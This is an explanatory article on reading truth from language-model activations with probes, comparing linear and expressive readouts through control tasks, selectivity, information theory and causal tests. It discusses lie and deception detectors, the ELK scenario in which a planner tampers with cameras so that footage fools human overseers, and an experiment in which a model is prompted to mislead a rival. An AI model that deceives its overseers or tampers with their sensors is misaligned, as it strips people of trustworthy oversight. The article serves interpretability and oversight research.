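# Simplicity limits on methods for reading truth or values from a model's internals

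## How truth is read from activations, and what a complexity limit restricts

Probing is a family of methods for finding what a neural network represents internally. A researcher records the numbers a network computes while processing an input, then trains a second, usually far smaller program to predict some property of the input from those numbers. In early work on language models, the property was mostly grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun. AI safety researchers use the same method to study whether a model represents a statement as true, or what the model values. A probe does not have to rely on what the model writes, which can be false even when the model's internals distinguish that falsehood from the truth.

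Many of these researchers restrict the second program to something simple, such as a weighted sum. They reason that a program too simple to compute an answer can only output one the network has already computed. Others dispute that reasoning, and researchers also disagree about what "simple" should mean.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. These vectors are the model's activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Like most researchers in this area, they read one vector per statement, taken from the final token at a chosen layer. A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before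 it, so only the final token's vector can combine information from the whole statement.

A researcher trains a truth probe on statements already known to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a widely used set of such statements from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." The researcher runs each statement through the model, stores the activation vector at the full stop, and labels it 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the probe so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model stays fixed.

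A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned offset. The product w·h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Since p is above 0.5 exactly when w·h + b is above zero, the probe is just a weighted sum and a threshold. The direction of w in activation space is called the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies.

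"Linear" describes what the probe computes, and researchers can find w in different ways. Logistic regression adjusts w to reduce the prediction error. Marks and Tegmark also tried a cruder method, which sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. The two methods can give different directions from the same data.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying deep networks. They worked on image recognition and compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. No layer can contain more information about a picture than the pixels do, but when they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The deeper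 layers had rearranged the information so that a weighted sum could extract it. A linear probe therefore tests only for information in that form, and its failure does not show that the information is missing.

The usual alternative to a linear probe is a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron. It computes many weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used 1,000 of these intermediate sums, called hidden units, by default. On activations of width 4,096, such a probe has about four million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe for true and false. Setting the negative sums to zero matters more than the number of weights, because it lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can capture.

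### Scoring a probe

A probe may fit its training statements but fail on new ones, so researchers use held-out testing, which scores the probe on statements kept out of training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20. Transfer is a more demanding test, in which the test statements are of a different kind from the training statements. In the two larger models that Marks and Tegmark studied, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

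Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a threshold that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every true-false pair in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would make it nearly perfect.

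### Three ways a good score can mislead

The first is memorising the labels. If a researcher labelled each of a few hundred city statements by coin toss and trained a linear probe on the results, the probe could fit them nearly perfectly, since 4,096 weights are enough to match almost any labelling of so few points. Held-out testing usually exposes this, but it can fail when statements about the same city appear in both the training and test data. If most of the statements about Lyon happen to be true, a probe that has memorised "true" for Lyon will also do well on held-out statements about Lyon. Hewitt and Liang worried about this with words that recur between training and test sentences, and their control tasks measure how well a probe can do through such memorisation. Splitting the data by city, so that no city appears on both sides, prevents the problem here.

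A readout can also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Suppose a model reads "The city of Paris is not in France," and its activations at some early layer encode two things: m, which is 1 if the city is in the country named, and n, which is 1 if the sentence contains "not". The layer does not yet encode whether the sentence is true. But the sentence is true when exactly one of m and n is 1, and a small neural network can learn that rule. The rule also works for cities that weren't in the training data, so the network would pass held-out tests, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model represents truth at that layer.

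A linear probe cannot do this with m and n alone. It would need b < 0 for "Paris is in Japan" and wₘ + wₙ + b < 0 for "Paris is not in France", which give wₘ + wₙ + 2b < 0. It would also need wₘ + b > 0 for "Paris is in France" and wₙ + b > 0 for "Paris is not in Japan", which give wₘ + wₙ + 2b > 0, and no values of wₘ, wₙ and b satisfy both inequalities.

The example is simplified, though perhaps not by much. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 of Llama, a direction that separates true from false statements but reverses when they contain "not" accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth. A direction that holds up under negation accounted for roughly 0.1, and overtook the first only by the middle layers. They conclude that the early layers have not computed truth yet. An expressive readout could therefore complete the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that,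 in the extreme case where activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this as the distinction between a property that is computable from the activations and one that is encoded in them.

A probe can also track something that correlates with truth, such as how probable a statement is according to the language model. For statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A probe that tracks this probability would therefore look like a decent truth probe on held-out cities. On the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is the country to which the model assigns the highest probability after "The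 city of Paris is not in", so the same probe would tend to get the labels backwards.

Probes do sometimes learn a correlate of truth instead of truth itself, whether or not that correlate is likelihood. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on plain city statements and tested them on the negated versions, and in layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0. Testing a probe on a new topic may not reveal the problem. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), a direction trained on affirmative city statements also worked on affirmative statements about scientific facts but failed on negated ones. Adding negated statements to the training data helps, but it removes only the correlates that negation reverses. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues,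 2026) tested eight published linear probes on data where truth conflicts with likelihood, with the belief of a character the model is playing, or with obedience to an instruction. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

A complexity limit most directly restricts a probe's ability to memorise and compute, since both take capacity. If a correlate of truth lies along a direction in activation space, a probe needs no more capacity to read it than to read truth.

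### What a limit can restrict

Researchers mean several things by a simple readout:

- **Function class.** The readout may be a weighted sum only, or a network with one hidden layer, and so on. This is what most people have in mind.
- **Rank**, the number of independent directions that a linear readout takes from the activations. Hewitt and Liang restricted it to as few as 2 for a probe that sorts words into 45 parts of speech. For a linear true/false probe the limit does nothing, because such a probe already uses a single direction. In a neural network the number of hidden units does a similar job.
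- **Weight size.** A penalty on large weights during training discourages the probe from leaning on tiny differences between activations.
- **Number of activations read.** The readout may see one token at one layer, or a sample of the numbers there. Alain and Bengio used a fixed random subset for Inception v3, another image network, whose first layers produce a few million numbers each.
- **Computation time**, meaning how many steps the readout may take before it answers. A weighted sum takes hardly any. The limit starts to matter when the readout is a large network that could do some reasoning of its own.
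- **Description length**, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, including the cost of the probe.

Hewitt and Liang also tried training on fewer examples, stopping training early, and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the input or the network during training. These methods affect how the probe learns but don't restrict the form of the final function.

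Which of two probes is simpler can depend on how complexity is measured. A linear probe that reads the final token at all 32 layers of Llama has 131,072 weights. A neural network with ten hidden units that reads a single layer has only about 41,000, but it can represent the negation rule, which no linear probe can build from m and n. Anyone who claims that simplicity protects against some failure therefore has to specify which kind of simplicity they mean.

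### Why accuracy cannot settle the choice

A complexity limit would matter less if researchers could label the cases they care about, because they could then try readouts of every size and keep the one that gave the right answers. They can do this for statements about cities, but mostly not for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field currently lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that collecting them faces several concrete obstacles.

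The hardest version of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, but people watching the footage see nothing wrong, so nobody can label these cases correctly. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage of a diamond, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. A readout that answers from what the predictor represents (a direct translator) can distinguish the two worlds, while one that answers as a human viewer would (a human simulator) cannot. Both readouts fit every label in training cases that people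 label correctly.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) produced a small version of this in an experiment. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations therefore receives the same labels whether it is meant to read the true bit or the prescribed answer.

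Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the system prompt being tested and one carried over from a reference prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations they scored AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, against the true bit. He could measure this difference because he had set the bit himself. A researcher who didn't know the bit would have two probes that were equally accurate on the ally conversations and disagreed on the rival ones. Restricting the function class would not help the researcher choose between them, because both are linear and read vectors of the same width.

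Choosing a readout requires a criterion besides accuracy, and researchers have proposed different ones. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes, and Barez and colleagues still advise using the least expressive probe that will do unless there is a reason to use a more expressive one. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what information the activations contain. Voita and Titov propose using description length to measure a probe's complexity together with its performance, without fixing a complexity limit beforehand. In the debate over eliciting latent knowledge, researchers worry that the simplest readout that fits the labels may be the human simulator. Some researchers drop the simplicity criterion and train whole language models to answer questions about activations, relying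 on varied training data to keep the answers faithful. Others propose testing a readout by changing what it reads inside the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

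## The case for simple readouts

Researchers who limit a readout want to be sure that the model did the work and not the readout. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An expressive readout can learn the task itself, so its success may show only that the activations contain the raw material for an answer.
2. A simple readout cannot learn the task itself.
3. So if a simple readout succeeds, the model has already worked out the answer.

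Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme case of an expressive readout. Engineers train a language model to write captions from the activations of a frozen image encoder. Formally, the language model is a probe on those activations. It writes grammatical captions, but nobody would conclude that the encoder represents English grammar.

The claim that a simple readout cannot learn the task is true only for some tasks. A linear probe cannot compute the negation rule, but it can compute "and". Marks and Tegmark built one dataset from pairs of city statements joined by "and". Suppose a layer encodes s, which is 1 if the first half is true and 0 if not, and t, which is the same for the second half, but does not encode whether the whole sentence is true. The sum s + t − 1.5 is above zero exactly when both halves are true, so a linear probe could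 still classify these sentences perfectly. A linear probe can compute less of a task than a neural network can, but researchers still need a way to measure how much it computes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can learn labels that the model could not represent. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using English sentences that linguists had tagged by hand with 45 classes. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it occurred. If "dog" drew the label for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the corpus carried it. They drew the labels with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags so that guessing would be about equally easy on both tasks.

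Since the labels are random, a probe can beat chance on the control task only by identifying the word from its activations and recalling the label it learned for that word. On words that weren't in the training data, its accuracy is no better than chance. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
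|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the neural network perform almost equally well on the real tags. But the network does nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is much better evidence, though the probe still learned 71.2 per cent of the random labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a simple readout cannot learn a task by itself.

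Hewitt and Liang found that reducing a probe's rank or number of hidden units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, at the time the most popular way to restrain a probe, slightly lowered the selectivity of the neural network probe. Cutting the training data from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400 also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than a separate label for each word. A penalty on large weights helped too, but only at the right strength, which they had to search for.

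Their other task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. The simple probe was bilinear, meaning it multiplies the vectors of two words through a matrix of weights. It scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so it learned the random labels better than the grammar. But even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned every probe for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers was the most accurate, at 92.8 per cent against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. They concluded that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

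They also ran a linear probe on a version of ELMo whose word vectors were trained but whose later layers were random. It reached 96.3 per cent on parts of speech, only 0.3 points behind the same probe on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, because the probe could identify individual words more easily in the random network. Accuracy alone could suggest that the trained layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing from context, so its accuracy needs a baseline before anyone credits the model.

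Control tasks measure how well a readout can memorise a label for each word, so they are less informative about a readout that computes the answer by combining features. A network with ten hidden units memorises much less than one with a thousand, but ten are more than enough to compute the negation rule. Hewitt and Liang saw what looked like computation in a readout. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", their neural network often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made less often. They hypothesised that the network detected a plural ending and a proper name separately, then wrongly combined them. Restricting the function class protects against a readout that computes the answer, and selectivity can only hint at whether the restriction is tight enough.

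### Control tasks in 2026

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but these measure memorisation only if the training and test data share something that a probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) meets this condition. It trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe trained on the real labels can outperform this control only by telling apart states at the same position.

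Other papers randomise the label of each example separately. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which probes for the difference between reasoning and memorisation, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.4875, close to chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D, and reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. But if no example recurs, the random label on one question doesn't help predict the label on another, so a probe of any size should score near chance on held-out questions. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show that the probe lacked the capacity to memorise. For a similar reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses no control tasks. Instead, it uses a single linear layer and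 ensures that no word appears in both the training and test data.

A control can also overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to read a model's answer from its intermediate activations, and scored them on how often the right token was among the probe's ten highest-ranked. On a task about the colours of objects, six cases scored above 0.82. A probe can score that high by listing the most common colours regardless of the object, and Nadaf rejected all six cases after comparing them with the control.

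Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure in the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Word identity is so easy to read from these models' activations that the probes learned the random labels better than the real ones. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the structure badly.

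### Other reasons to prefer a linear probe

One reason to prefer a simple readout is that the rest of the model can use what it finds. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. If a weighted sum can extract a property, a later layer can extract it in one step. If extracting the property takes a large network, the few remaining layers may be unable to do it. Davies and Khakzar describe a related argument that, because a classifier's output is a set of weighted sums of its last activations, training must have made the classes linearly separable by that point. They add that nothing forces earlier layers to do the same, and truth probes mostly read earlier layers.

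A linear probe generally needs fewer labels than a neural network because it has far fewer weights to fit. This matters for a property like deception, where trustworthy labels are scarce. Hewitt and Liang's results with 400 sentences are encouraging for parts of speech, but the smaller training sets sharply reduced accuracy on the grammatical-dependency task. Very small training sets also make memorisation a problem again. Cover's 1965 theorem on how many labellings a linear boundary can produce makes this problem precise.

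Linear probes are sometimes almost as accurate as nonlinear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) replaced linear probes with one-hidden-layer networks on small models trained for synthetic tasks. In one comparison, the score rose from 0.961 to 0.969 in a transformer and from 0.804 to 0.852 in Mamba, a different architecture. In models trained on a different target, the nonlinear probes generally did worse than the linear ones.

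Finally, a linear probe for a yes-or-no question is a single direction, so researchers can inspect it by measuring its angle to other directions, or by adding it to the activations and watching what the model does. A probe that is a neural network with a million weights is harder to check this way. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, they found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", so the feature separating them cannot be truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two datasets separated along a common direction.

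### The linear representation hypothesis

This helps only if the model stores the property in a form that a linear probe can read. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong claim that every feature a network uses lies along a direction from the weak claim that some do. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and counterexamples like this refute the strong claim. The weak claim is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample.

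Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented if some weights W and offset b satisfy

E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

where h is the activation vector, y is the correct value of the feature, ℓ measures the error, E takes the average over the dataset, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. For truth probes this is enough, and it doesn't matter whether days of the week lie on a circle.

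When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small GPT model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were 99 per cent accurate. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was.

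Researchers do not understand well why networks would represent information as directions. One suggestion, which Lee and colleagues call largely speculative, is that networks store information in forms that take little computation to retrieve. Another is that relations tend to become linear when they often occur together in training text, as countries and their capitals do, while rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives, do not. The mathematical results cover only the final layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the difference.

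### Marks and Tegmark's causal test

A linear probe can show that a property is available in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a truth direction by moving activations along it and measuring whether the model's judgement changed.

The Geometry of Truth compares directions from logistic regression with the difference of means, θ, which runs from the average false activation to the average true one. The two can differ when statements vary in something besides truth. Suppose the statements are about cities that differ in fame, and the model encodes fame along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Fame then affects a statement's position along the truth direction, and logistic regression tilts its own direction to cancel that effect. The tilt improves classification but moves the probe away from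 the direction along which the model encodes truth. Fame doesn't affect the difference of means if the cities in the true and false statements are equally famous on average.

For the test, they gave the model two labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words, then a third to label TRUE or FALSE. They added θ to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. They scaled θ so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe output as the average true one. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones TRUE, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it labelled false ones FALSE.

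With directions learned only from city statements, the difference of means scored 0.77 at making LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, and 0.90 at the reverse. Logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19. Adding negated statements to the training data raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.97 for the difference of means, and to 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression. Both kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. So the model does use something along these directions, but a researcher could not have told which direction had the larger effect from the probes' accuracy or from the restriction to linear probes.

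A third set of directions complicates the result. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference of means from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on that text were poor at telling true statements from false, yet this direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, possibly because truth and the probability of the text have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. Their better evidence that the model represents more than probability comes from datasets where truth and probability conflict, on which probes trained for likelihood did worse than chance.

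### How training could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text keeps track of truth because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2.1 per cent of event mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what follows.

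They reproduced this in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies reduces the error in predicting the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

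bits. The gain is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, but it is never zero as long as some sequences are false.

The trained network computes truth by cancellation. Its attention layer subtracts the subject and adds the attribute it has memorised for that subject. It also subtracts the attribute that actually appears and adds the subject to which that attribute belongs. If the subject and attribute match, these four terms largely cancel and leave a short vector. Otherwise, all four remain and the vector is longer.

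A linear probe cannot use length alone, because the false vectors lie on all sides of the true ones. The network then normalises each vector, dividing it by its length. Suppose each of the four pieces has size 1, and every vector also contains a shared component of size 1. A true sequence then has length 1, and a false one has length √5, or about 2.24. After normalisation, the shared component is 1 in the true sequence and about 0.45 in the false one, so a threshold between these values separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that truth is linearly separable in their model with this normalisation but not without it.

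When all the parameters were trained with ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, a full-size model, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.6 times as probable after true sentences as after false ones. Adding the difference of means tended to raise the probability again after false sentences.

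The evidence from Llama fits the hypothesis but does not show that Llama uses cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one route to a truth direction and probably not the only one. They also use "true" to mean whatever attribute the training data usually pairs with a subject. If most of the training text repeated a mistake, the mechanism would produce a direction that classified the mistake as true.

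### Correlates of truth

The argument for simple readouts addresses probes that memorise the labels or compute the answer themselves, but not probes that track a correlate of truth. High selectivity does not rule these out either. A linear probe that tracks how probable a statement is will do well on the city statements and badly on random labels, which are unrelated to probability, so its selectivity will be high. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property itself, but it can equally indicate that they encode something correlated with it.

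Researchers can add controls for particular correlates, but these rule out only the correlates they thought to include. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on short character strings from the text alone to see how much it can predict without the model's activations. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training. He requires comparisons with random labels and with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. With his corrections, none of his tests showed contamination, even on models deliberately trained on the test items.

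No control helps when the target and its correlate agree on every training example, as the true bit and the prescribed answer do in Jayabahu's conversations with an ally. In the conversations with a rival, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1.

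## The case against limiting the readout

Limiting the readout prevents some false discoveries, but it can also hide information that the activations contain. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that researchers should use whichever probe performs best, however complex it is.

### Probing as a measurement of information

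Pimentel and colleagues start from what a probe is for. If it is meant to show how much the activations reveal about a property, then the quantity to measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the activation vector. H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the statements in a dataset are true and half are false, H(T) is 1 bit. If the activations determine whether each statement is true, H(T | R) is 0, so I(T; R) is also 1 bit.

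Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would require the exact probability of each label given each vector, which a probe only estimates. The probe's average error, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer, is at least H(T | R), and equals it only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 has an error of 0.74 bits, so it shows that the activations contain at least 0.26 bits of information about the label. If a better probe gives the right answer 0.9, the bound rises to 0.85 bits. The activations are the same in both cases, but the weaker probe underestimates their information by more. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each of their estimates and kept the one that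 did best on validation data.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that no function of the activations can contain more information about a property than the activations do, so a probe can learn the task only if the information is already there.

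They also object that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes context matter. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one label everywhere. They add that choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They reply that the neural network that mistook "Systems" for a plural proper noun still made fewer errors overall than the linear probe, so the linear probe was more misleading.

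### Every layer contains as much as the sentence

The data-processing inequality applies to the language model as well as to the probe. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the text does. If every text produces different activations, the text can in principle be recovered from them, so they also contain no less. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, an early transformer, and the proof does not depend on anything BERT has learned.

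This result is awkward for truth probes. If a sentence about a city is enough to determine whether the sentence is true, it contains the full 1 bit of information about its truth, and so does every layer that has different activations for each sentence. That would include the early layers of Llama, where Poulis and colleagues concluded that the model had not yet computed truth, and even the layers of a network with random weights. A perfect probe would score perfectly on all of them, if necessary by learning for itself which cities are in which countries. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, writing that a perfect probe, under their definition, provides insights about language and not about the representations.

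Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. But BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.29, although in theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, since they also identify the word. The information was harder for the probes to extract from BERT with the data they had.

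Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use simple probes to measure this ease of extraction, because it indicates whether later parts of a model could easily use the information. They agree that it is worth measuring but say that nobody has defined it well. Counting a probe's layers doesn't work, because a wide enough network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function. Some of them soon went further in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), agreeing that accuracy alone is uninformative about a representation and proposing to weigh it against complexity. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz found selectivity almost equivalent, in theory and in practice, to the comparison with fixed word vectors that Pimentel and colleagues had proposed in its place.

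The information-theoretic argument therefore does not justify unlimited probes if the question is what the model has worked out. It does show that a limited probe can miss information, and how much that matters depends on how networks store it.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a layer encodes two numbers, x and y, each either 1 or −1, and a researcher wants to know whether they differ. The function that computes this is called exclusive-or, and the negation rule is another version of it.

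| x | y | Signs differ? | x − y − 1 | x · y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe that outputs "yes" when x − y − 1 is above zero gets three of the four points right, and no linear probe can do better, for the same reason that none can compute the negation rule. A probe that outputs "yes" when x · y is negative gets all four right, because the product is negative exactly when the signs differ.

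A linear probe trained in the usual way gets fewer than three of the four points right. If all four points are equally common, the "yes" points and the "no" points have the same average, (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. Logistic regression learns zero weights and gives every point a probability of 0.5. The AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a layer with no relevant information, even though x and y together determine the answer.

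A linear probe for lying could fail completely even if separate linear probes could perfectly read both the answer a model represents as true and the answer it is about to give. On a yes-or-no question, the model is about to contradict what it represents as true exactly when those two answers differ, and a single linear probe may not be able to detect that difference. A researcher who suspected this could train the two separate probes and compare their outputs.

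The example doesn't favour expressive readouts, though. A neural network readout that learned to multiply x by y could detect every lie, but it would be doing the multiplication itself. To decide whether a non-linear readout has found something that belongs to the model, researchers need to know what the model does with the information.

### Non-linear codes in trained networks

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, looked for non-linear encoding of grammar in multilingual BERT. They began with a linear probe by Hewitt and Manning, which learns a matrix B that transforms each word's vector. It adjusts B so that the distance D between two transformed vectors approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. White and colleagues replaced D with

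√(2 − 2 · exp(−D² / 2σ²))

where σ is a constant. This adds no learned weights, and the new distance levels off for words that are far apart. An algorithm then builds a tree by linking the words that are closest together. The new probe recovered more of the correct links in all six languages they tested, with the score rising from 57.96 to 62.77 per cent in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT may encode some of its grammatical information non-linearly.

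These scores don't support that conclusion. The new distance increases whenever D does, so for any given B both distances rank the pairs of words in the same order. The algorithm that builds the tree uses only that order, so the linear probe would produce the same trees if it used the matrix the non-linear probe learned. The new formula seems to have helped by changing what the probe learned in training, and White and colleagues observe that it puts more emphasis on nearby words. When they measured how well the probes ranked all the distances in a sentence, the non-linear probe beat the linear one in only three of the six languages.

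Later support is limited. In a student project, *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) could not reproduce the probe because they found its design unclear. They built their own version, which applies the non-linear function to each word rather than to each pair. On the last layer of BERT, it scored 69.71 per cent and a linear probe scored 66.65. On a larger BERT, the scores were 60.77 and 60.10.

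Engels, Michaud and colleagues have stronger evidence in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) because they changed the activations and measured the effect. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, while Llama completed 29 day problems and 143 month problems correctly.

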